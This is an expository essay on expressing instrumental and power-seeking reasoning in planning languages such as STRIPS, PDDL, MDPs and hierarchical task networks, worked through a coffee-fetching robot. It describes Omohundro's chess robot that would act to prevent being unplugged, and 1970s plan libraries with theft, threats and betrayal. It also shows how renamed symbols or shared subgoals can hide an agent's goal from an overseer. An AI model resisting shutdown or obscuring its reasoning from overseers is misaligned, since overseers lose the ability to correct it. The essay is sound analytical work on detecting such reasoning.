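# Can instrumental and power-seeking reasoning be written in planning languages?

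## Planning languages and the question put to them

A planning language is a formal notation for describing a situation, the actions that can change it and a goal, in enough detail for a program to work out which actions lead to the goal. Such a program is a planner, and the sequence of actions it returns is a plan. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966 and the effort to give some autonomy to Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Shakey's planner combined operations into sequences, such as moving between places, pushing objects and blocking doors with them. People have since used planners for freight logistics, space missions and video games.

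Several writers on the risks of advanced AI worry about instrumental reasoning, in which an agent pursues something, such as money or its own continued operation, because it helps with something else. They worry in particular about power-seeking, the pursuit of means that would help with almost any goal. They have made much of their case in prose. Planning languages describe exactly how means lead to ends, which raises the questions of how much of this reasoning could be written in one and whether a person overseeing an AI system would learn anything from the result.

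### The claim that very different agents share subgoals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the claim its best-known early form. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include improving themselves, protecting their goals from modification, protecting themselves, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

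Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, illustrated the idea with a robot that plays chess, and Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, went through the steps. Suppose the robot's utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how desirable it finds them, rewards only winning games against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so futures in which somebody unplugs it score very low, and a robot that maximises expected utility acquires the subgoal of preventing them. The utility function contains nothing about survival; the robot acquires this subgoal only because it has to be running to play. To win more games, it also has a reason to get computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors.

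The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the claim more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that attaining any of several instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent subgoal among modern humans, but people don't have a drive to do it.

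Bostrom's supporting arguments come with conditions. The one for self-preservation applies only if the agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future and could still help to achieve it by being around. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular body. An agent without technology that makes it easy to gather resources, or to turn them into something useful, may find that more of them are not worth the effort. Bostrom also warned that even where the convergent reasons hold, an observer cannot easily predict which actions will follow, since a capable agent may think of ways to reach its goal that do not readily occur to us. This warning matters a good deal for any notation in which a person must list the actions beforehand.

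The chess argument already has the form of a planning problem. Playing has a precondition (the robot is running), and a possible event would remove it, so the robot has a reason to prevent that event. An overseer might like to see such reasoning written in that form. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) describes the ultimate aim of conceptual work on instrumental goals as predicting, detecting and managing them better, while noting that the empirical evidence about them was limited. Detection is hard when the reasoning is in ordinary language. An AI system that writes "first I will make sure nothing interrupts the job" might mean that it will save its files, or that it will disable the stop button. A planning trace is a written sequence of actions together with the states or subgoals that justify them. Each step includes the conditions it needs and the changes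 it makes, so disabling the button would have to appear as an action.

Planning languages also allow a modest program to check the output of a much more capable one. The checking program, called a validator, replays a plan one action at a time to test whether every action is executable and whether the plan reaches its goal. This takes effort roughly in proportion to the plan's length. By contrast, Aiello and Georgievski note that deciding whether a plan exists at all is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

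### STRIPS

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, introduced both a planner for the Shakey project and the style of action description that most later languages inherited. Their states were sets of formulas in first-order logic, and a theorem prover decided which of them followed from which. The version in use today is simpler. A STRIPS problem has four parts, P = ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

- F is a finite set of fluents, facts about the world that can be true or false and that actions can change;
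- I, the initial state, is the set of fluents that are true at the start;
- A is a finite set of actions;
- G is the set of fluents that must be true at the end.

A state is simply the set of fluents true at a given moment. Each action a has a list of preconditions pre(a), an add list add(a) and a delete list del(a). The agent can take the action in state s only if every precondition is true there, that is, if pre(a) ⊆ s. The action then removes its delete list from the state and adds its add list:

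s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state produced by the actions before it, and the final state contains all of G.

The order of deletion and addition is a convention, and sources differ on it. UT Austin's lecture page *STRIPS* gives the rule above, with deletion first. Aiello and Georgievski put addition first, and so does *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025). The results differ only when the same fluent is on both lists. For example, a general action "move from x to y" in which x and y are both the office deletes "at the office" and also adds it. The robot is still at the office afterwards if deletion comes first, but has no location if addition comes first.

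Anything on neither list stays as it was. This rule was the original paper's answer to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. An earlier system by Cordell Green expressed actions as logical axioms and needed further axioms for what did not change, for instance that objects keep their positions when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes instead named only the relations that an action affects and assumed that the rest remained valid. This saves a great deal of writing, but it also means that the planner works as if any effect the modeler forgot to list did not exist.

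### PDDL

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard file format for such problems. A committee under Drew McDermott of Yale devised it for a planning competition in 1998, and Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, documented it. A PDDL problem comes in two parts. The domain file contains the types of object, the predicates and the actions; the problem file contains particular objects, an initial state and a goal. Actions have parameters, so that one definition covers every robot and every café. The action of buying coffee might look like this:

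```
(:action buy-coffee
  :parameters (?r - robot ?c - cafe)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?c) (has-money ?r))
  :effect (and (not (has-money ?r)) (has-coffee ?r)))
```

The `not` in the effect serves as the delete list. Beyond this STRIPS core, the 1998 language allows conditional effects, the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", and safety constraints. A safety constraint is a background condition that must hold at the end of a plan unless it was already violated at the start. The manual's example is a software agent that must not delete files without a backup on tape.

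In *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long (2011) describe the extension they made for the 2002 competition. It adds numbers, so an action can require a robot to hold at least three euros and then reduce the balance by three. It also adds actions that take time, and plan metrics, so whoever writes a problem can ask for the plan that uses the least energy, for example, instead of any plan that works.

Two features of PDDL bear on instrumental convergence. The first is that it separates the domain from the problem. Bostrom's thesis is about many final goals, while a single STRIPS problem has one, but a researcher can pair the same domain file with a series of goals and see which subgoals recur. The second is that Ghallab and colleagues wanted the language to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, and to leave out "advice" about which actions to use for which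 goals. A domain file written on this principle can record that coffee costs money, but it does not contain a recommendation to get money.

The 1998 language also had a syntax for hierarchical task networks, in which a person writes methods for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. The syntax was not widely adopted. Fox and Long report that hierarchical planners differed too deeply from one another for a standard to succeed.

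### Markov decision processes

Uncertainty and degrees of success require a different model. A Markov decision process, or MDP, has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state, earlier history doesn't help predict the next one. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor (0 ≤ γ < 1), makes later rewards count for less. The optimal value of a state is the highest expected total any policy can achieve from it. POWER, a formal measure of how much an agent can do from a state, averages these optimal values over many reward functions.

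Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) show in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that classical planning problems are a special case of MDPs. Each action has one certain outcome, the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal state, and nothing happens after that. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* likewise describes the state model behind a STRIPS problem as a deterministic MDP. A general result about MDPs therefore applies to STRIPS problems too, provided its conditions hold for deterministic worlds with this kind of reward.

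MDPs can also represent exogenous events, which are changes that the planning agent did not cause. In the running example of Boutilier and colleagues, mail arrives in a mailroom with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the robot is doing. The modeller can describe the event separately and then combine it with the robot's action, or include it in the action's transition probabilities from the start. The robot will make the same choices either way, but a person reading the model can see much more easily from the separate description that the robot did not cause the change.

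### What the classical setting assumes

Classical planning, the setting of plain STRIPS, is simple because it makes strong assumptions. Aiello and Georgievski list a finite set of states, a complete and observable initial state, actions with exactly one possible result, and a world that changes only when the agent acts. A plan either satisfies its goal or fails to, and classical planning does not model time explicitly.

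In Fox and Long's view, the world also contains only finitely many objects. They do not let actions take numbers as arguments, partly because many planners generate every possible action instance before searching. The planner therefore works with a fixed set of objects and actions.

Aiello and Georgievski call the classical planning model fully observable, while Boutilier and colleagues call it non-observable and add an assumption of omniscience. An omniscient agent knows the initial state and can predict every effect perfectly, so it doesn't need to observe anything while it acts. In practice, both descriptions lead to the same kind of plan, a fixed list of actions that the agent can carry out without observing the results.

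PDDL makes the closed-world assumption, treating every fact missing from the initial state as false unless the domain file declares otherwise. This is convenient, but it can make a person's mistake in writing the file look like resource-seeking by the robot. Suppose a robot needs coins for its task and already has them in its tray, but the person who wrote the file forgot to list them. The planner will send the robot to fetch money, and the trace will show it collecting cash it did not need.

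Extensions relax most of these assumptions one at a time. PDDL 2.2 lets a problem file list facts that change at fixed times regardless of what the agent does. PPDDL, a probabilistic dialect, adds uncertain effects and rewards, so it can describe Markov decision processes (MDPs). With any of these extensions, somebody must still choose the vocabulary of facts and actions first.

### A robot that fetches coffee

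Earlier work in this literature also uses office robots that fetch coffee. In the example from Boutilier and colleagues, the robot gets coffee just by being in the coffee room. The version here adds a price and a locked cupboard, so the robot must first obtain the means to reach its goal.

A robot in an office has to deliver coffee. A key is on its hook, and money is in a locked cupboard. The model has ten fluents: `at-office`, `at-café`, `key-on-hook`, `has-key`, `cupboard-locked`, `cupboard-open`, `money-in-cupboard`, `has-money`, `has-coffee` and `coffee-delivered`. Four are true initially: `at-office`, `key-on-hook`, `cupboard-locked` and `money-in-cupboard`. The only goal is `coffee-delivered`. There are seven actions.

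| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| take key | `at-office`, `key-on-hook` | `key-on-hook` | `has-key` |
| open cupboard | `at-office`, `has-key`, `cupboard-locked` | `cupboard-locked` | `cupboard-open` |
| take money | `at-office`, `cupboard-open`, `money-in-cupboard` | `money-in-cupboard` | `has-money` |
| go to café | `at-office` | `at-office` | `at-café` |
| buy coffee | `at-café`, `has-money` | `has-money` | `has-coffee` |
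| return | `at-café` | `at-café` | `at-office` |
| hand over | `at-office`, `has-coffee` | `has-coffee` | `coffee-delivered` |

The shortest plan uses each action once, in the order of the table. The state develops as follows.

| After | Fluents that are true |
|---|---|
| (start) | `at-office`, `key-on-hook`, `cupboard-locked`, `money-in-cupboard` |
| take key | `at-office`, `has-key`, `cupboard-locked`, `money-in-cupboard` |
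| open cupboard | `at-office`, `has-key`, `cupboard-open`, `money-in-cupboard` |
| take money | `at-office`, `has-key`, `cupboard-open`, `has-money` |
| go to café | `at-café`, `has-key`, `cupboard-open`, `has-money` |
| buy coffee | `at-café`, `has-key`, `cupboard-open`, `has-coffee` |
| return | `at-office`, `has-key`, `cupboard-open`, `has-coffee` |
| hand over | `at-office`, `has-key`, `cupboard-open`, `coffee-delivered` |

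A validator does this bookkeeping. If the robot goes straight to the café and tries to buy coffee, the validator stops at the purchase because `has-money` is false.

Even in this small example, the conventions save a lot of writing. Seven actions and ten fluents make 70 pairs. Each action changes two fluents, so in 56 pairs the action leaves the fluent unchanged, and the rule that unlisted facts persist means none of those 56 has to be written out. Ten fluents allow 1,024 combinations, but the robot can reach only twelve. No other seven-step plan works, and every longer plan contains wasted movement, such as a trip to the café and back before the robot has any money.

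In plain STRIPS, a plan with a wasted trip is as good a solution as the short plan, but a discounted MDP ranks it lower. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for handing over the coffee and nothing for anything else, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The short plan earns the reward at step 6, counting from 0, so it is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A plan with one useless trip is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, a discount factor can also account for the chance that a process ends at any moment, as when a robot breaks down. Then 0.53 is the probability that the robot lasts long enough to finish, and in this model it can reduce the risk of failure only by finishing sooner.

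At the end of the plan, the robot still has the key and the cupboard is still open, because no listed action returns the key or closes the cupboard, and the goal covers only the coffee. No one can switch the robot off, take back the key or spend the money first, because the model has no other agents and no events.

### Expressible, derived, recognisable

"Writing" instrumental reasoning in a planning language could mean any of three things. The reasoning is *expressible* if a person can encode it in fluents and actions, *derived* if a planner produces it without being given it, and *recognisable* if a checker can identify it from the trace.

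Behavior that is easy to express in a planning language may never appear in a plan. A fluent `has-spare-key` and an action that takes a spare key from a drawer are enough to describe a robot that collects keys. But a planner searching for the shortest way to deliver coffee will never use that action, because no other action has a spare key among its preconditions.

The ordinary key, by contrast, appears nowhere in the goal, but every plan for delivering coffee passes through a state in which the robot has it (planning researchers call such a fact a landmark). The same is true of the money, and the planner has derived both. A sceptic may object that the domain's author put them there by writing that coffee costs money and that the cupboard needs a key. The best reply available is the distinction between physics and advice. Shops require payment, and the author would have recorded that fact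 for any customer, whereas a written method that began "to get coffee, first fetch money" would have given the planner its conclusion. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Fox and Long, who adopt the principle, concede that every model simplifies and that none is free of decisions that could influence its use. For example, an author who gives a robot thirty ways to acquire money and one way to ask for help has biased the result without writing any advice.

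A reader also cannot always tell from a plan whether the planner derived a subgoal. If we change the goal to `coffee-delivered` and `has-key` together, having the key becomes an end in itself, but the shortest plan is the same seven steps because the robot finishes with the key in either case. The reader has to look at the problem file to find the difference.

Similarly, reasoning that a planner derives may not be recognisable to a reader. The coffee plan begins with taking the key, opening the cupboard and taking the money, but these three steps are also the complete plan of a robot whose only goal is to have the money. Somebody who sees the steps and not the goal cannot tell which robot this is. Recognising the reasoning also depends on the names. If `has-money` is renamed `f8`, and every other fluent and action is renamed in the same way, the planner finds the same plan and the validator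 accepts it, but a reader cannot tell that `f8` means money unless somebody who knows what the symbols stand for explains it.

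## Chaining subgoals

People designed planning languages to handle chains like the one from the coffee back to the key. Nilsson and Fikes organised the original STRIPS planner around means-ends analysis, a strategy they took from earlier problem-solving programs. The planner compares the current state with the goal and looks for an action that would remove part of the difference. If the robot cannot take that action yet, the action's unmet preconditions become new goals. Planning this way routinely generates instrumental subgoals, so the programmer doesn't have to specify that money is useful.

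### Working backwards from the goal

*Duality in STRIPS planning* (2013) describes two ways to search for a plan. Progression starts from the initial state and applies actions until it reaches the goal. Regression starts from the goal and computes what must have been true before the last action, then before the action preceding that, and so on until the initial state meets every requirement. Both can find the coffee plan, but progression may find it without representing any reason for taking the key, since any sequence of actions that reaches the goal will do. Regression adds the step of taking the key only because opening the cupboard requires it.

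Let g be the set of facts that must be true after an action a. The action is worth considering if it adds at least one fact in g, and it must not delete any of them. The facts that must be true beforehand are then

regr(g, a) = (g − add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

That is, regr(g, a) contains the desired facts g, minus those that the action a supplies, plus those that it requires. If the action deletes a desired fact, the regression is undefined. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the definition in this form. In every state that contains regr(g, a), the robot can take the action, and the resulting state contains g.

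For the coffee errand, the regression runs as follows.

| Regressing through | Facts needed beforehand |
|---|---|
| (goal) | `coffee-delivered` |
| hand over | `at-office`, `has-coffee` |
| return | `at-café`, `has-coffee` |
| buy coffee | `at-café`, `has-money` |
| go to café | `at-office`, `has-money` |
| take money | `at-office`, `cupboard-open`, `money-in-cupboard` |
| open cupboard | `at-office`, `has-key`, `cupboard-locked`, `money-in-cupboard` |
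| take key | `at-office`, `key-on-hook`, `cupboard-locked`, `money-in-cupboard` |

The last row is exactly the initial state, so the search can stop. Each row describes the final part of a plan, which *Improving Heuristics Through Relaxed Search* (2011) calls a plan tail. A plan tail will succeed from any state that meets its preconditions.

The condition about deletion matters when a goal has several parts. Suppose somebody wants the robot to have coffee and still have the money. Buying coffee supplies the coffee but deletes `has-money`, so it cannot be the last step. (In this office, no other last step works either.)

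The formula can produce subgoals that are impossible to reach. Before the hand-over, the robot must be at the office with the coffee. Buying coffee adds `has-coffee` and deletes neither of these facts, so the formula allows it as the preceding step. But the resulting subgoal requires the robot to be at the office and the café at the same time. A planner has to work out separately that no such state is reachable.

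A regression trace can distinguish the ordinary robot from the one that also has the key as a goal, which the plan's seven steps alone cannot do. In the ordinary robot's trace, `has-key` appears only in the row where the cupboard requires it, while in the other robot's trace it appears in the goal and in every later row except the last. A reader with the trace but without the problem file could therefore tell that the key is one of the second robot's goals. However, the seven steps achieve both goals, so a validator would accept either trace as a justification of the plan. A trace reveals a robot's goal only if the planner used that trace to choose the steps.

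*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* also lists plan monitoring among the uses of regression, since the regressed set contains only facts that bear on the goal. An instrumental subgoal therefore lasts only as long as some later step depends on it. Once the robot has reached the café, the rest of the plan needs only `at-café` and `has-money`, so the plan still works if a colleague has hung the key back on its hook.

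### Protecting a fact until a later step uses it

A partial-order planner collects the steps of a plan without putting them in sequence, and orders two steps only when something forces it to. Boutilier and colleagues name SNLP and UCPOP as popular planners of this type. They keep track of the purpose of each step with causal links. A causal link consists of a step that produces a fact, the fact itself and a later step that needs it. These are some of the links in the coffee plan:

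```
take key       --has-key-->        open cupboard
open cupboard  --cupboard-open-->  take money
take money     --has-money-->      buy coffee
go to café     --at-café-->        buy coffee
buy coffee     --has-coffee-->     hand over
return         --at-office-->      hand over
```

A step threatens a link if it deletes the link's fact and could fall between the producer and the consumer. The planner can remove the threat by putting the step before the producer or after the consumer. If neither is possible, it has to try a different plan. For example, going to the café deletes `at-office`, which has been true since the start and which the robot needs to take the key, open the cupboard and take the money. The trip therefore has to come after all three. Returning deletes `at-café`, so it has to come after the purchase. The links and these threats are enough to put all seven steps in their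 original order.

Suppose the domain file also contains an action that spends the money on a newspaper. Between taking the money and buying the coffee, this action would threaten the link for `has-money`, and at any other point the robot has no money to spend. No coffee plan can therefore include the newspaper, so the planner in effect reserves the money for coffee.

The reservation applies only to the robot's own steps. Defending the money or the robot's own operation against other people requires a model in which they act too. Ware and Young's *CPOCL* adapts causal links to one such case, story generation. An ordinary planner leaves no link threatened, but theirs keeps some threatened links and marks certain steps as not executed, so that the conflicting plans of several characters can coexist. If a thief in such a story planned to steal the robot's money, the theft would threaten the link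 between taking the money and buying the coffee.

Of the notations considered so far, causal links come closest to what an overseer would want to read, because they make the purpose of each step part of the plan. A program can follow the links from a step to the goal. If the robot also picked up a spare key, no link would lead from that step to the coffee, and a checker could flag it as serving no purpose in the plan.

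### Landmarks

A causal link shows what the money is used for in one plan, but not whether the robot could have got the coffee without money. Regression doesn't show this either. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, a regressed set records only that the goal can be reached by a particular choice of actions.

*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) studies landmarks, which are facts that no plan can avoid. A fact L is a landmark of a planning problem if, for every plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that solves the problem, L is true either initially or after some action aᵢ. Facts in the initial state or the goal are trivially landmarks. If a problem has no solution, every fact is a landmark because no plan can be a counterexample, so the definition is useful only for solvable problems. In the coffee problem, all ten fluents are landmarks. The interesting ones are in neither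 the initial state nor the goal: `has-key`, `cupboard-open`, `has-money`, `at-café` and `has-coffee`.

Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, just like planning. It is so hard because confirming a landmark means showing that a planning problem has no solution. A fact that is false at the start is a landmark exactly when removing every action that adds it makes the goal unreachable.

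Planners get around this by solving a relaxed problem that ignores the delete lists. Facts then never disappear, so a program can keep adding reachable facts until no new ones appear, which takes only polynomial time. To test whether `has-money` is a landmark, the program removes the action of taking money. The robot can still get the key, open the cupboard and go to the café, but it cannot buy anything, so `coffee-delivered` is unreachable. Restoring the delete lists cannot make more facts reachable, so `has-money` is a landmark of the original problem too.

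Every landmark the test finds is real, but it can miss some. Suppose the robot has to buy a coffee and a sandwich, each purchase uses up one banknote, and one banknote is in the cupboard and the other in a closed drawer. The robot has to open the drawer. In the relaxed problem, however, it still has the banknote from the cupboard after spending it, so it can buy both items without opening the drawer. The relaxation is therefore good for showing that a robot needs money, but not how much it needs.

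Landmarks also come in an order. Hoffmann and colleagues say that L has a greedy necessary order before L′ if, whenever a sequence of actions makes L′ true for the first time, L was true immediately before. In the coffee problem this gives

`has-key` → `cupboard-open` → `has-money` → `has-coffee` → `coffee-delivered`

This is the same instrumental chain, but it is now a property of the problem rather than of a particular plan. Hoffmann and colleagues add a weaker "reasonable" order for cases in which achieving one fact too early means having to undo it. Getting the money comes before reaching the café in this order, because although the robot could go to the café first, it would have to leave to fetch the money and then come back. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a working planner that approximates these orders with simpler tests, which rely on recognising facts that cannot be true together.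 Such conflicts are easy to detect when the facts assign different values to the same variable, as `at-office` and `at-café` do for the robot's location.

Hoffmann and colleagues used the ordered landmarks to divide large problems into smaller ones for existing planners. Across eight domains, two versions of the planner FF ran consistently faster, sometimes dramatically, and the planner LPG ran faster in about half of the domains. The plans were usually slightly longer. Such subgoals are therefore useful to the planner itself, and a program can extract them from the action descriptions without human help.

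### Subgoals that many goals share

Testing Bostrom's convergence thesis requires more than one errand. Suppose the café also sells sandwiches, a post office sells stamps, and each purchase uses up the money. The robot can go from the office to either place and back, and it has an action for handing over each item. The three errands share the same domain and initial state, and they have these landmarks.

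| Fact | Coffee | Sandwich | Stamps | Share of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `has-key` | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 |
| `cupboard-open` | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 |
| `has-money` | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 |
| `at-café` | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| `at-post-office` | no | no | yes | 1/3 |
| `has-coffee` | yes | no | no | 1/3 |

The last column gives the fraction of goals for which a fact is a landmark, a simple measure of convergence. Having money scores 1 and having coffee scores 1/3, although both are subgoals of the coffee errand.

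*Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same idea to stop an opponent whose goal is unknown. In its example, the police are chasing a terrorist who may leave the city by bus, train or plane. The paper defines a counterplanning landmark as a fact that is a landmark for every goal the opponent might have and that the preventing agent can remove before the opponent stops needing it. In the office, someone who wanted to stop the robot without knowing its errand could take away the key or the money. The robot last needs the key at the second step and the money at the fifth, so there is more time to take the money. The method assumes that the opponent cannot achieve the landmark again once it is gone.

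They also use planning centroids, the reachable states with the lowest average cost of achieving the possible goals. In the example of the three errands, where every action costs 1, a robot at the office with money in hand is four steps from finishing any of them. The centroid is the state in which the robot is at the café with money. From there it is three steps from delivering coffee, three from delivering a sandwich and five from delivering stamps, an average of about 3.7. Once it buys a coffee, it can no longer complete the other two errands. A robot preparing for an unknown errand would therefore do best, on average, to fetch the money, go to the café and wait. In experiments by Pozanco and colleagues, agents that moved toward a centroid before they knew the opponent's goal stopped the opponent more often than agents that waited to find out.

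Bottleneck states in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, are similar to landmarks. A bottleneck is a state that successful paths often pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms, whereas a landmark is necessary for every successful path.

The strictness of landmarks is a serious limitation. If the café let the robot charge coffee to an office account, the robot could get coffee without the key or the money, and this one added action would lower `has-money` to 2/3. Bostrom's claim doesn't require a subgoal to be necessary, since money could raise the chance of success even if every errand could be done without it. Shared landmarks are therefore sufficient evidence of a convergent subgoal within a model, but a subgoal can be convergent without being a landmark.

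Convergence also makes it harder to recognise a final goal. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses landmarks to infer an agent's goal from its observed actions. Its methods were at least comparable in accuracy to the best alternatives, and substantially faster. But in the office, an observer who sees the robot take the key, open the cupboard and take the money learns nothing about which errand it is on, because all three errands begin that way. If the robot then goes to the café, the observer can rule out stamps, but can't tell whether the errand is for coffee or a sandwich until the robot buys one. The more goals a subgoal serves, the less an observer can infer from it about the final goal. An overseer who sees an agent acquiring money can tell that the money would be useful for many purposes, including harmless ones.

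### Hierarchical task networks

In the formalisms so far, a planner works out the subgoals from descriptions of actions, but in a hierarchical task network (HTN) a person writes them down. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gave a precise definition of this approach, which most practical planning systems had used over the previous fifteen years or so. A primitive task is an action that the robot can carry out directly. A compound task, such as making a round trip, is one that the planner must break into parts, and a method gives one way to do so. The planner replaces compound tasks with the parts listed in their methods until only primitive tasks remain. It then looks for an order for them that satisfies all the constraints.

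For the coffee errand, three methods are enough:

```
deliver coffee  =>  get money, fetch coffee, hand over
get money       =>  take key, open cupboard, take money
fetch coffee    =>  go to café, buy coffee, return
```

The planner starts with "deliver coffee", replaces it with three tasks, then replaces "get money" and "fetch coffee" with three actions each, which produces the familiar plan. An author can also require a fact to stay true between two tasks, for instance `has-money` between taking the money and buying the coffee. Erol and colleagues call these stretches protection intervals. They serve the same purpose as causal links, but the author writes them instead of the planner.

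Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than STRIPS planning. For example, a task "serve" can have two methods, "take cup, serve, return cup" and "take cup, return cup". In the valid plans, the robot takes some number of cups and then returns the same number. No STRIPS problem has exactly these plans, because keeping track of any number of cups requires infinitely many states, and a finite set of fluents has only finitely many. A program can, however, translate any STRIPS problem into an HTN problem with the same plans.

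This expressive power makes HTN planning undecidable in general, meaning that no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. A search will eventually find a plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none. Erol and colleagues proved this by encoding two context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of symbols, as an HTN problem that has a plan exactly when both grammars can generate the same string. No algorithm can decide for every pair of grammars whether they have a string in common. STRIPS planning is decidable because there are finitely many states and a plan never has to pass through the same one twice. HTN planning is also decidable if the methods contain no loops, as with the three coffee methods.

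Greater expressive power does not mean that the planner discovers more subgoals. An HTN planner accepts only plans it can build from its methods, even if some other sequence of actions would also work. Erol and colleagues regard this as an advantage and give the example of someone without a driver's licence who needs to get to New York. A STRIPS planner with suitable actions could produce a plan to learn to drive and get a licence. An HTN domain can rule this out by making the driving method available only to an agent who already has a licence. In the office example, a coffee method that applied only when the robot already had money would stop it from going to the cupboard. Whoever writes the methods can block an instrumental subgoal this way without describing everything that would be wrong with it.

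The restriction depends on the planner being unable to add steps. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011) considers planners that may insert tasks no method calls for, and proves that plan existence is then decidable. Such a planner could complete a method that listed only "buy coffee, return, hand over" by inserting the trip to the café and the steps for getting the money. It could also insert a driving course before the trip to New York, so the licence requirement would no longer exclude that plan. Combining written methods with search can also be practical. In *Search Complexities for HTN Planning* (2013), Alford translated many HTN problems into PDDL and found that even small, incomplete amounts of HTN knowledge could greatly improve a classical planner's performance.

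HTN plans are easy for people to read. The tree shows that the robot took the key as part of getting money, which was part of delivering coffee. But the tree records where the author placed a step, which doesn't prove that the step was needed. If the author had put "take spare key" under "deliver coffee", the spare key would look like part of the delivery, even though regression would never produce that step. HTNs therefore express instrumental reasoning very well and make it fairly easy to recognise, but they derive subgoals only to the extent that the planner can go beyond its methods.

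### Plan libraries for persuasion and conflict

In the 1970s, researchers tried to write down the strategies people use on one another, including coercion, as general methods for a computer. Their work is the strongest historical test of how far an author can get by listing instrumental reasoning. Most of them wanted programs that could understand stories. Schank and Abelson's *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) distinguished scripts, which describe familiar routines such as eating in a restaurant, from plans, which contain general knowledge for novel situations. Their *Plans* explained two years later that nobody can write a script for every possible story.

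*Using Knowledge to Understand*, by Schank and also from 1975, gives the example of John, who wants to become chief supervisor at a plant and decides to get some arsenic. Readers understand this without a script for becoming a supervisor. Schank explained this by proposing a general goal state, POWER, with plans attached to it. The same plans would explain the arsenic if John wanted to be king or president of a men's club. Schank expected the plan for POWER to be fairly complex, and turned to a simpler world of talking bears who look for food.

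A hungry bear needs to get food, which involves finding it, going to it and taking it. If somebody else controls the food, the bear needs a plan for gaining control of an object. Schank listed seven methods, or "planboxes":

- asking for it;
- giving the owner a good reason to hand it over;
- offering a favor;
- offering another object;
- stealing it;
- threatening the owner;
- overpowering the owner.

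Each method has preconditions. Stealing an object, for example, requires knowing where it is and that its owner is absent or distracted, while a threat works only if the owner fears the consequence. The choice of method depends partly on questions such as whether the bear is honest and whether it is more powerful than the owner.

Schank noticed that the same methods serve many goals. Offering somebody an object can help a character gain control of something else, win affection or gain power, for which his example was buying votes. He expected that a very small number of goals and planboxes would be enough to define the plans people use. This is close to instrumental convergence, written as a library of reusable methods three decades before Omohundro's paper. However, Schank supplied the convergence from his knowledge of people, and the program doesn't derive it.

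A STRIPS planner can produce a plan that includes theft without having a method for stealing. Suppose a colleague's purse is on a desk, and an action allows the robot to take money from it. The coffee errand now needs five steps instead of seven, since the robot can skip the key and the cupboard. A planner looking for the shortest plan will choose the one that uses the purse. The domain file doesn't represent ownership, so the planner can't distinguish this from any other way of getting money.

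James Meehan's story generator Tale-Spin implemented much of this theory, and Wardrip-Fruin (2008) traces one of its stories in *EP 5.2*. Arthur Bear is hungry, so he needs honey. To get honey, he has to know where some is. To find out, he has to persuade George Bird to tell him, and to ask George, he has to be near him. Arthur therefore walks to George's tree. Meehan wrote the general methods, and the program assembled them into this chain for a world it had just created.

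The methods could also combine in ways Meehan had not intended. In an early version, Joe Bear offered Irving Bird a worm in exchange for the location of some honey. Joe did not know where to find a worm, so he asked Irving, who refused to tell him. Joe then offered Irving a worm for that information as well, and the story repeated this indefinitely. Erol and colleagues excluded this kind of loop by requiring methods to be acyclic. Meehan instead had the program check whether a character already had a goal, or had already failed to achieve it, before adding it.

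*The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell, 1979) extended the approach to conflicts, in which one actor tries to block another's goal or get around such a block. Carbonell reported that about forty rules covered most situations. At least two of them describe power-seeking behavior. One is to threaten something the opponent values more than the disputed goal. Another is to cooperate with a partner until the shared goal is achieved and then turn on them, as Jesse James does in an example about a train robbery.

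One of the rules applies when two actors need a resource that only one plan can use at a time. If their goals conflict, or if the actor has tried and failed to find a substitute and to take turns, the actor should make control of the resource a high-priority goal. Carbonell's example is a couple who both need the car. John could ride his bicycle or wait until Mary comes back, and the rule gives him the goal of controlling the car only if neither option works. This goal is clearly instrumental and has explicit conditions, but again the author wrote it into the rule.

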